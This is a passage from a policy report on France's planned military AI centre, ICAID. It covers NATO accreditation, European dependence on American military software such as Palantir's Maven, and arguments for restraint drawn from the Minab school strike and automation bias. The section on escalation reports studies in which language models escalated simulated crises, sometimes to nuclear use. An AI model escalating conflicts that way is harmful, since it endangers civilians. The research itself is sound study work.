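Most of NATO's AI bodies do a different job from the one France has planned for ICAID. The strategy sets out principles but will not help a procurement officer choose between two drone detectors. The national experts on the review board can agree on guidance, but they are not a permanent staff for running trials. DIANA helps companies that want to sell technology, while ICAID would advise the ministries that buy it. A permanent team of 34 people to help ministries choose, test and introduce AI would be new.

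ICAID's work on testing would overlap with NATO's. It could deal with this by accepting the alliance's principles and definitions and concentrating on the details they leave open, such as how many images of vehicles in snow a fair test needs.

La Lettre's reports offer modest support for France's case. If the alliance was close to approving an AI centre in May, people inside it must have thought there was room for one alongside the existing bodies. But Allied Command Transformation had no centre to assess, and the allies never gave final approval.

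The argument about the United States is weaker than it seems, because a NATO centre in Rennes would very probably have opened without any American officers. An accredited centre has only the staff that countries choose to send, and the United States is withdrawing its own. France has not excluded the Americans from ICAID either, as it says the centre is open to like-minded nations. But accreditation would have allowed Americans serving in NATO headquarters to ask the centre for work and use the results, even if their own government had sent nobody.

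France's best argument for going ahead without NATO is speed, given the ministry's 2030 target for readiness. Suppose the allies agreed on the new policy in mid-2027 and France then made its offer. If the partners took a year to negotiate the memoranda and NATO needed another ten months, as it did with Utrecht, accreditation would come in the spring of 2029. France could have opened the centre without waiting for accreditation, once the partners had signed, but hardly before mid-2028. Armed forces are buying AI now, and advice that arrives in 2028 will be too late for many of their contracts.

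France might have gained very little by not waiting for NATO. If the allies approve the draft early in 2027, waiting would have delayed the centre by only a few months, and the partners may have to rewrite founding texts they have just finished negotiating. But in November France could not count on approval that soon, and rewriting a few documents is fairly little work for an earlier start.

Leaving the scheme has only postponed the need for American consent, because NATO recognition will still require the agreement of every ally. A centre that has already produced useful work should be a stronger candidate than one that is only proposed, but it could also be harder to fit into NATO's rules if its members have grown used to their own procedures.

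### What NATO recognition would add

NATO recognition would bring ICAID hardly any money. The main benefits would be a wider audience for the centre's work and a formal link to NATO's commands.

| | With NATO accreditation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | The sponsoring nations pay; NATO money is available only in exceptional cases | The members pay |
| Work for NATO commands | Formal requests, which the centre should put first | Informal requests, if the members agree |
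| NATO doctrine | The centre can look after allied publications | Member governments can put its drafts forward |
| Countries outside NATO | They can take part but have no vote | The members decide |
| International status | The Council may grant it under the Paris Protocol | The members need another legal arrangement |

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, a headquarters makes a formal request by entering its question in an online system, for example whether it can trust an AI planning tool. The centre checks whether it has the people and knowledge to answer. Allied Command Transformation sets priorities if there are too many requests. Then the centre's steering committee, on which the sponsoring nations vote, accepts or rejects the work for the coming year's programme.

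NATO cannot give a centre orders, so recognition would leave ICAID's members in charge. But they would be under some pressure to put NATO's questions ahead of their own. With a staff of about 34, ICAID could spend much of the year on a few large requests.

The system is also rather slow for AI. Headquarters should normally send their requests before June for work in the following year, and a model that an officer asks about in May may have been replaced twice by the time the centre reports. A centre can take on urgent requests if it has people to spare, but ICAID could also do that without accreditation if a NATO headquarters asked and the members agreed.

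Recognition would make the most difference in doctrine. The accredited centres are custodians of 42 allied publications, responsible for drafting and updating them. They also support more than 150 NATO-approved courses, which train nearly 20,000 people a year. If ICAID became custodian of a publication on testing military AI, its methods would reach officers in all 32 allied countries.

Without recognition, the centre's members would have to take its work to NATO themselves. A Swedish delegate to a NATO standardisation group could propose a test method from Rennes, and the other four governments could support it. This would take longer, and other allies might suspect that the method was designed to suit French industry. But the group would seriously consider a proposal backed by five governments.

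Accreditation would also make contact with the alliance easier in smaller ways. Allied Command Transformation gives each accredited centre a named expert to deal with. Every two years the centres can show their work to officials at NATO headquarters in Brussels, most recently on 12 and 13 May 2026 (NATO, 2026). Some contact is possible without accreditation. Officials from allied defence ministries can already apply for access to the unclassified website where the centres share documents, which includes a section on what a new centre must do to qualify. Defence24 noted that the centre for countering hybrid threats in Helsinki cooperates with the alliance without NATO accreditation.

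Staying outside NATO's accreditation scheme has at least one advantage for ICAID, which is that it can give countries outside the alliance a vote. Those countries can contribute to an accredited centre and use its work, but they cannot vote on its steering committee. The five governments behind ICAID may want to give Ukraine a vote, since it has more recent experience of AI in combat than any of them. If they did so and later applied for accreditation, they would have to withdraw that vote, which would be awkward.

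The partners could avoid such trouble by drafting the founding texts to fit NATO's rules. They could reserve votes for NATO members, open courses to every ally, and follow NATO's definitions and standards from the start. Most of the text could then serve as the operational memorandum if NATO lifts the pause. France would still have to make its offer, negotiate the functional memorandum with Allied Command Transformation, pass the assessment and win the consent of all the allies, but the centre could already be running by then.

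## The case for less dependence on American military software

Part of the argument for ICAID is about dependence on the United States. France wants technological sovereignty, which means having enough control over the technology it depends on that no outside supplier or government can withdraw or limit it. European armies are far from having this in AI. They get most of their advanced chips, much of their computing and some of their most important software from American companies. In 2025 and 2026, several governments began to treat this dependence as a military risk.

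### Palantir and Maven in Europe

The American company Palantir makes software that combines data from many sources. Its Maven Smart System helps officers sift drone video, satellite images and reports from units, identify threats and choose a response, such as an attack. According to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon has made Maven its core military software and used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and Ukraine uses it widely.

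NATO bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations in March 2025. It signed the contract only six months after stating its needs and did not publish the price.

Several European forces also deal with Palantir directly. Britain announced a partnership in September 2025 that could bring the company up to £750 million of defence work over five years. Poland's defence ministry signed a letter of intent with Palantir the following month. The Dutch armed forces use some of Palantir's software but want a European replacement within two years. Governments publish little about which units use which programs, so there are probably other users.

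Germany and France are moving away from Palantir. Their domestic intelligence services chose software from the French company ChapsVision instead, and the German armed forces excluded Palantir when buying cloud services, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany has also left Palantir off the shortlist for its next big military data system. The governments behind ICAID disagree about the company, however, as Poland signed a letter with Palantir about a year before declaring its intention to join the centre.

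### What Europe gets from whom

How quickly an army would feel the loss of an American supplier depends on what it was buying.

Losing access to American chips would take the longest to affect France. Nvidia supplies most of the processors that train and run large AI models, and has them manufactured in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives Europe some bargaining power, but no European company could replace Nvidia soon. If the United States stopped sales, France's military supercomputer Asgard would keep running on its existing Nvidia chips, but France could not easily enlarge it, and within a few years it would fall well behind newer machines.

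The United States came close to restricting sales of these chips in Europe. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to Poland while exempting France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

An army that rents space in a data centre could lose access to its computing in a day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70% of the European cloud market. Their share of the military market is probably lower, because most of the overall market is civilian and armed forces tend to keep their secrets on their own machines.

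A legal demand for data is more likely than a shutdown. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored in Europe. Inside Telecom's *France Builds Decentralized AI Mesh to Survive US CLOUD ACT Chokehold* cites this law as Germany's reason for keeping Palantir out of its military cloud projects. According to Ourahli and Mennesson, the French ministry addresses such problems by setting strict data security rules for foreign companies, and in the long run it wants Europe to make its own advanced hardware.

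A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and France's independence in using one depends mostly on who holds that file. If the French defence ministry has a Mistral model on its own computers, the model will keep working even if Mistral goes bankrupt, though it will stop improving. But if officers use a model in an American data centre, the company or the US government can cut off access at any time.

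The strongest AI models are American. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies need to be able to use AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. The intended use is coordinating a whole campaign, in which missile strikes, cyberattacks and jamming have to happen in the right order.

Data-integration software such as Maven is probably the hardest to replace quickly, because much of the work is in building a separate link to every radar, drone feed and supply database, with rules about who may see what. If Palantir withdrew, a copy on the customer's servers might run for a while, but the links would fail one by one as the other systems changed, and a new supplier would have to rebuild them. Palantir could also raise its price at renewal, and a customer with hundreds of links would have little choice but to pay.

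*L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech* (Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) goes further and describes Europe as totally dependent on outside companies for platforms, infrastructure and de facto standards. That is too strong for France, which runs Asgard itself, but it is a fairly accurate description of a small army with no computing centre or AI agency.

Evaluation is different because nobody can take a test method away from an army that has learned it. European forces depend mainly on sellers to judge how well AI products work. A ministry that has never tested Maven against a rival product has to rely on Palantir's claims and on what American officers tell it. ICAID plans to supply evaluation, rather than the other things an army needs for AI.

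### Why the concern grew in 2025 and 2026

In Brussels on 18 June 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised NATO allies, announced a review of American forces in Europe and called for a "NATO 3.0", according to NPR's *Hegseth announces in Brussels a review of U.S. forces in Europe* (2026). The review does not affect software contracts, but it made European governments ask what other American support they could lose.

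Europeans were already taking on more of NATO's work. In February, the alliance announced that Italy would take over its command in Naples and Britain its command in Norfolk, while Germany and Poland would take turns leading the one in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, according to KAS, a German political foundation. The United States kept the top post. NATO bought Maven for the command that includes these headquarters, so the new European commanders will probably run their operations on American software.

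A complete break between the United States and Europe looks unlikely, but Washington could use Europe's dependence as leverage. The European Leadership Network's *‘Europeanising’ NATO* (2026) predicts neither the collapse of the alliance nor a full American withdrawal. *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)* describes an analysis by the Berlin think tank SWP in which the United States exploits Europe's reliance on American cyber security to force concessions in foreign and defence policy.

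In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate, the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with it and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. In November 2026, Ukraine reported disruptions along the whole front line to its access to SpaceX, the American company whose satellites carry much of its military communication. Whatever the cause, the disruptions showed how much an army can come to rely on one foreign company.

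American policy on military AI has changed too. According to ICDS, Europeans used to assume that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with principles the allies had agreed. The second Trump administration puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. A European army could therefore buy a system that meets its rules and later receive an update that violates them.

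#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over a military customer's terms of use took place in the United States. In 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI companies OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth about $200 million each. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the account in the court's opinion. President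 Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a French AI safety newsletter.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic went to two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*)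 thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

A European army that builds a planning tool on an American model is at risk from both sides in such a dispute. The company can forbid a use the army thinks it needs, and the US government can pressure the company for reasons unrelated to Europe. A supplier that lost much of its American business, for example, might stop maintaining the version its European customers use.

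The Pentagon objected to conditions set by an American company, but Mistral or Helsing could set conditions too, so the case does not show that European suppliers would be safer in every respect. An army is better protected if it has its own copy of the software and a contract that clearly states the permitted uses.

### European suppliers and European money

Europe has a growing number of companies in this field, though most cover only part of what Palantir offers.

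| Company | Country | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Language models, including for the French ministry |
| Helsing | Germany | Battlefield software and drones |
| Thales | France | AI for naval combat systems, with Naval Group; also backs Arcadia |
| Safran.AI, formerly Preligens | France | Analysis of satellite images |
| ChapsVision | France | Data analysis for intelligence services |
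| Quantum Systems and Stark | Germany | Drones |

Helsing's Clarity, which the company unveiled in November 2026, is a direct rival to Maven. It runs hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, on the customer's own servers, according to Stanciuc's *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (2026). That would prevent a foreign cloud provider from switching it off. Helsing says it could deliver a first version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to face Russian forces in a war, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). It is hard to say how close Clarity comes to Maven until soldiers have used it there.

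France is relying on Arcadia, its planned command system. Alexandre Lahousse, the deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters that Arcadia would have several suppliers and that the agency wanted to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026. He also said a version would be ready for use in the field by mid-2027. The ministry's date for entry into service is the end of 2027 at the earliest. The two dates are compatible if some units get an early version first.

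Germany is running its own selection of AI tools for faster battlefield decisions, and its forces were evaluating 30 in September. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads the German military's cyber command, expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026).

After President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz met in July, the German government published a text stating that the two countries "will examine" a European digital backbone for defence, considering Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions" (Bundesregierung, 2026). This is much weaker than the pledge to build a rival to Palantir that was reported in headlines.

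Berlin fears that Arcadia would only replace dependence on America with dependence on France, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. It has some reason to be careful, because the two countries' joint fighter aircraft project collapsed earlier in 2026 after years of disputes between Dassault and Airbus over the work.

Ukraine has shown that a country can build such software without being rich. Its Delta system combines data from drones, satellites, radars and ground units, and can help direct a strike within minutes. But Ukraine built Delta in wartime, with soldiers who could report a fault the same day, and still uses Maven alongside it.

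#### Loans, grants and contracts

European defence spending rose 14% in 2025 to €864 billion, according to *A European NATO* (Athanasopoulos, 2026). The European Union has added SAFE, which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases. It also has EDIP, a programme with about €1.5 billion in grants for the defence industry. IAI (2026), an Italian research institute, calls EDIP's budget for 2026 and 2027 modest, but thinks the programme can encourage longer-term joint projects while SAFE funds urgent purchases.

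When countries use SAFE loans to buy AI together, the supplier must be free to change the product's design without permission from a country outside the scheme. A European company that only resells an American system should fail this condition. But most of the money will go on missiles, air defence and other equipment. PubAffairs Bruxelles published an argument that the EU's rearmament plan pays too little attention to a military AI strategy for the next few years.

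Military AI contracts are still small beside these sums. In 2022 the French procurement agency gave Preligens a framework contract worth up to €240 million over seven years. The Pentagon's four contracts of 2025 came to about $800 million, more than twice AMIAD's reported budget of €300 million. European governments could afford to match the Pentagon's contracts, but they would have to agree on what to buy, because five separate orders of €50 million will not produce the same software as one of €250 million.

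### What it would cost to leave American suppliers

*Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp has a commercial interest in saying so, but some of Palantir's users share the concern. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had yet to find another product that could combine such varied data so flexibly. Government and military officials also told Reuters that Europe has nothing to match Palantir's scale, number of users and experience in war.

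Germany seems to accept this and wants to go ahead anyway. A person familiar with its shortlist told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but would be good enough, and would keep national data under German control. The person said the candidates should meet about 80% of the forces' needs within a year.

Whether 80% is enough depends on what is missing, which the percentage alone doesn't show. German officers will manage if they have to type a supply report by hand. But if the system takes ten minutes instead of one to send a drone's sighting to an artillery battery, the target may have moved and the battery may have come under fire.

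Changing the software would also leave larger dependencies in place. Athanasopoulos writes that Europe still needs the United States for intelligence and surveillance, long-distance transport aircraft, air-to-air refuelling, missile defence, satellites and nuclear deterrence. Even on German servers, Clarity could have much less to display if American satellites stopped supplying images.

Allies that switch to other software would also still have to work with NATO, which uses Maven. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* identifies "unmanaged decoupling" as the greatest danger, in which NATO's and the EU's efforts diverge and leave the allies less ready in a crisis. If the German army changed its software and nobody built a reliable link to Maven, a German brigade might have to read target coordinates to a NATO headquarters over the radio.

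These costs are a good reason to replace American software gradually. Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin (2026) argue in *Making defence European again* that Europeans cannot copy the American approach to security and should build on what they have: NATO's command structure for operations, the EU for money, and small groups of states for quick changes. NATO could keep Maven while national forces introduce European systems beside it. Running two systems is expensive, but an army that did so would have a backup and could use its own exercises to judge when the European system was ready to take over.

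### Would ICAID reduce the dependence?

ICAID will not make chips, run data centres, train models or write software that could replace Maven. If the United States cut off access to its software, the members would have the centre's guides and about 34 people who understand the problem well. Sceptics can also point out that Ourahli and Mennesson trace the limits on French independence to capital markets, advanced chips and computing infrastructure, and that a centre for advice and testing can do almost nothing about these.

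The sceptics are less convincing if they mean that members should spend the money on software instead. AMIAD alone is aiming for 300 staff, so 34 more people spread over five countries would add little. Most of ICAID's foreign staff would represent their own forces' needs, which they could hardly do from inside a French development team.

The defenders argue that divided demand holds back European companies. "We have a lot of knowledge in Europe," the Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters, but he said it was very fragmented. A start-up that wants to sell to five armies may have to meet five lists of requirements and pass five sets of tests, while an American rival can develop its product for the Pentagon and then offer it to everyone. If the five ministries asked for the same things, the start-up could build its product once.

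The centre could also write requirements that make any supplier easier to replace. For example, a system might have to work for a week without a connection to its maker, and let the army export all its data in a format that another company's software can read. The members could also ask for the open architectures that the French procurement agency already wants in its contracts. Palantir could bid under such rules and might meet many of them, but the members would be less dependent on the company even if it won.

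ICAID might not write such rules, though. France wants it to help armies adopt AI faster, and the quickest way would often be to buy the American product that already works. A French officer may want a requirement for independence that a Polish colleague sees as an obstacle to getting good software before a war. The partners have not said how they would settle such a disagreement.

Honest tests could increase dependence on American software. If the centre compared Maven with its European rivals and Maven won easily, commanders would have a strong reason to demand it. Withholding the result would ruin the centre's reputation, so common tests can help only those European products that are already nearly good enough. The tests could still show a company like Helsing where it is behind. They might also ease the quarrel over Arcadia, since Berlin would be more likely to trust a good result if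 German officers had helped design the test.

The centre will come too late for the first big decisions. France intends to award contracts for Arcadia by the end of 2026 and Germany expects its prototype in the second quarter of 2027, but ICAID is not due to open until that summer. It could still influence the updates and renewals that follow. The Dutch search would fit its timetable better, but the Netherlands has not said it will join.

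On balance, ICAID could make its members somewhat better at avoiding dependence when they buy software, but it would do very little about their dependence for chips and computing.

The best evidence of whether the centre works would be its members' tenders over the next few years. Its defenders would be right if several members copied its requirements, instead of each ministry writing its own list, and suppliers changed their products to comply. The number of contracts that go to European companies would be a poor measure of the centre's effect, because Germany left Palantir off its shortlist before ICAID existed. A better test would compare systems that members bought before and after the centre began work. In an exercise, an army could cut a system's connections to American companies for a week and record which functions failed. It could also ask a second supplier to take over the data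 and record how many months that took.

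## The case for restraint in military AI

Some critics of military AI see speed as a large part of the danger. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, as well as campaigners against autonomous weapons, legal researchers and a protest group in Rennes. AMIAD's director, by contrast, gave speed as a reason for creating ICAID, and people who disagree about NATO, Palantir and Arcadia mostly agree that European forces should adopt AI faster. Most of the critics' writing is about military AI in general, but much of it applies to a centre intended to bring AI into operations sooner.

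In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC accepts that well-designed software may help commanders avoid harming civilians, and it does not ask armies to give up AI. The submission treats autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing those targets, separately from decision-support systems, which only make recommendations to a person who then decides.

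For about ten years the public debate has largely been about autonomous weapons, as Dorsey, Bo, Bode and Schwarz note in a joint submission to the UN, posted on the website of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. ICAID will probably deal more with decision support, because armies already use it widely.

### The school in Minab

The worst recent case involved decision support. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead (Калинин, *Провал разведки и технологий*, 2026). A UN mission put the total at 157 and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

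The school in Minab was next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the United States had once classified the building as a naval site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a program not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

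Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick its most important targets. Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Bloomberg, the school site was among its recommendations.

Accounts differ on what caused the deadly strike on an Iranian school. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who had built the target lists, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg about outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American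 general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible. A database probably held an old entry, Maven passed it on, and somebody approved it.

One strike cannot show how often such software is wrong. Armies also made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American databases still listed its old address. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is impossible to know whether analysts working without Maven would have spotted the school.

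The case shows why the number of targets matters. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to check one target properly. A thousand targets then take 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for about 42 analysts. If an army buys software that produces targets ten times faster and then cuts the staff who check them, it will miss more old entries even if the software never makes a mistake.

The ICRC describes other sources of error. Where several systems feed one decision, a mistake in the first can spread through the rest. Training data also becomes less useful once a war starts, because the enemy changes its behaviour. A program that learned to find tanks in open fields may do badly when the enemy hides them in barns. The *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, adds that competition between states makes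 them more likely to use AI where it is unsuitable.

### Deferring to the machine

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve whatever the software recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. The ICRC considers this bias particularly strong under stress and warns that an officer could become a "human rubber stamp".

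The best-known reports of people approving AI-selected targets with little review come from Gaza. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although a check had found the system wrong in around 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the figures, but 20 seconds would be far too little time to identify the roughly 10% of names that were wrong.

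*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a test of automation bias in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were civilians answering a survey, so the size of the effect may be quite different among officers in combat. Still, the result suggests that a short introductory course could increase over-reliance on AI, which is relevant to a centre that plans to spread good practice.

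Better software does not remove the risk that an officer will approve a wrong recommendation. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to stop checking closely, and will probably approve the 201st even if it is wrong.

### Faster escalation

Armies buy decision-support software largely to act before the enemy does. The ICRC argues that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. If a drone crosses the Polish border at night, for example, officers need time to find out whether it is attacking or has strayed off course. If both sides have software that can prepare a strike in minutes, each may fear that if it waits, the other will fire first.

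Researchers have tried to measure how much AI models tend to escalate conflicts. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had five language models play eight invented countries over 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and in 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer ones against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the crises.

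Both studies gave models a power that no government has offered them. The results also depended on the researchers' scenarios and instructions, and no real lives were at stake. They are of little relevance to software that sorts drone images, but rather more to a headquarters that uses a language model to suggest options in a crisis.

Faster analysis could also reduce the danger if commanders used the time saved to verify what they had been told. Whether they would depends on their orders and training, so ICAID could usefully examine the question.

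### Who answers for a mistake

The ICRC stresses that the people who use a system must obey the law, and that the system itself cannot. It is often hard to tell which people are responsible. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, finds that responsibility may be spread across design, testing, purchase, deployment, supervision and use, and that it becomes harder to trace when a system changes over time.

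Criminal courts usually need to show that a defendant intended a crime or knew what would happen. An officer who trusted a program that had passed its tests may have had neither intent nor knowledge. The state remains responsible under international law, but it may not admit anything. Five months after the strike on the Minab school in Iran, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Accountability was already a prominent question in March, when the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) set out the legal issues with the researcher Marta Bo.

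A single country supplied both the missiles and the target list for that strike. ICAID could make the chain of responsibility longer. Suppose German and Italian officers in Rennes write a test, French software passes it, and a Swedish unit then uses the software, which mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The unit can blame the test, the officers who wrote it can blame the French developers, and the developers can blame the conditions in which the unit used the software.

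### The protest in Rennes

Opposition to defence AI in Rennes began before ICAID. A local group says in Anti-Tech Resistance's *European Cyber Week* (2024) that it forced the cancellation of a conference at that event in November 2024. The group objects to AI as such. It complained that the state was spending large sums on defence AI without democratic consultation, and feared that the authorities would one day use systems like Lavender against unrest in France. It also mocked the claim that AI would make France sovereign, since the country was welcoming more than €4 billion from Microsoft for data centres.

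The group overstated part of its case by blaming Lavender for more than 40,000 deaths in Gaza, since no single system can account for the whole war. Its complaint about consultation is fairer. Although AMIAD's director has answered deputies' questions in public, France announced ICAID at a press briefing, and the partners are to settle its rules among themselves. The fear that the technology will be used within France is also worth taking seriously, because a program that finds people in drone images can find them just as well at a demonstration.

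The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom also objects on moral grounds, arguing that decisions on the use of force need human emotion as well as judgement, and that AI carries gender and racial bias (WILPF, 2025). Better tests might reduce the bias, but they could not answer the objection about human emotion.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of war, covers AI like any other means of fighting. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, according to an ICRC explainer. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, and the speed of an army's software does not excuse a failure to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed such a failure.

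Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state adopting a new weapon or method of war to first determine whether international law would prohibit its use. All five countries behind ICAID are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not. The ICRC wants states to include decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons in these legal reviews, and to repeat the reviews after any change that alters what a system does. Repeating them would be demanding for software that its maker updates every month.

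ICAID cannot carry out legal reviews for its members, because each state has a duty to do its own. But it could help them share the technical work. A Polish lawyer reviewing a French program, for example, needs to know how the program fails.

European Union law adds little restraint. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is mainly because member states kept these matters largely under their own control when they wrote the EU treaties. EU lawmakers also considered international law the better framework for the use of lethal force.

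Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a military system depends on the purpose it is used for. If an army lends its vehicle-recognition program to the border police, the Act may apply to that use, as CMS explains. The EU also has some influence through its European Defence Fund, which does not pay for weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. But this is a condition for research grants, and a government can still build such a weapon at its own expense.

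### Geneva, Paris and French policy

Critics want a treaty on autonomous weapons because existing law does not mention them. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for binding rules and warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

The best chance for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons came in Geneva in November, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an instrument.

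*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal had clear majority support early in the week, but by Thursday objections covered all its main provisions. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia still rejected the word "negotiate", so the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They also dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

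Ziegler (2026) reported that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended with minimal consensus, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the conduct of fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden said they intended to join ICAID hours before the talks in Geneva ended. The timing was a coincidence, but the centre's members were left to decide for themselves what limits to put on the technology they want to adopt.

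Since 2019, French governments have refused to let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions. In 2021, the armed forces ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that can change their own rules of engagement or start an attack without human control. But it accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their targets and limits and stay in control. A drone that steers itself to a tank an operator has picked would be acceptable under these conditions.

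In February 2025 France promoted the same idea abroad with the Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, which it launched around its international AI summit. The signatories promised not to let a weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This promise is political and has no legal force. The French Ministry of Defence wrote in *AI Action Summit*, the programme for the military talks held alongside the summit, that AI raises "legitimate concerns" about respect for humanitarian law.

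The five governments have not always backed the same rules. In 2022 France, Germany and Sweden joined four other European countries in proposing to ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Italy signed a similar proposal in 2023. That year Poland joined the United States, Britain and others in supporting a draft that stayed closer to existing humanitarian law. All five have endorsed the non-binding, American-led political declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI.

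These texts might not have prevented the strike on Minab. They mainly concern machines that act without people, and at Minab a person very probably approved the target. A government can sincerely reject fully autonomous weapons and still buy software whose recommendations its officers have no time to question. This is the strongest argument for restraint at ICAID, because the centre will work on that kind of software.

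### The supporters' reply

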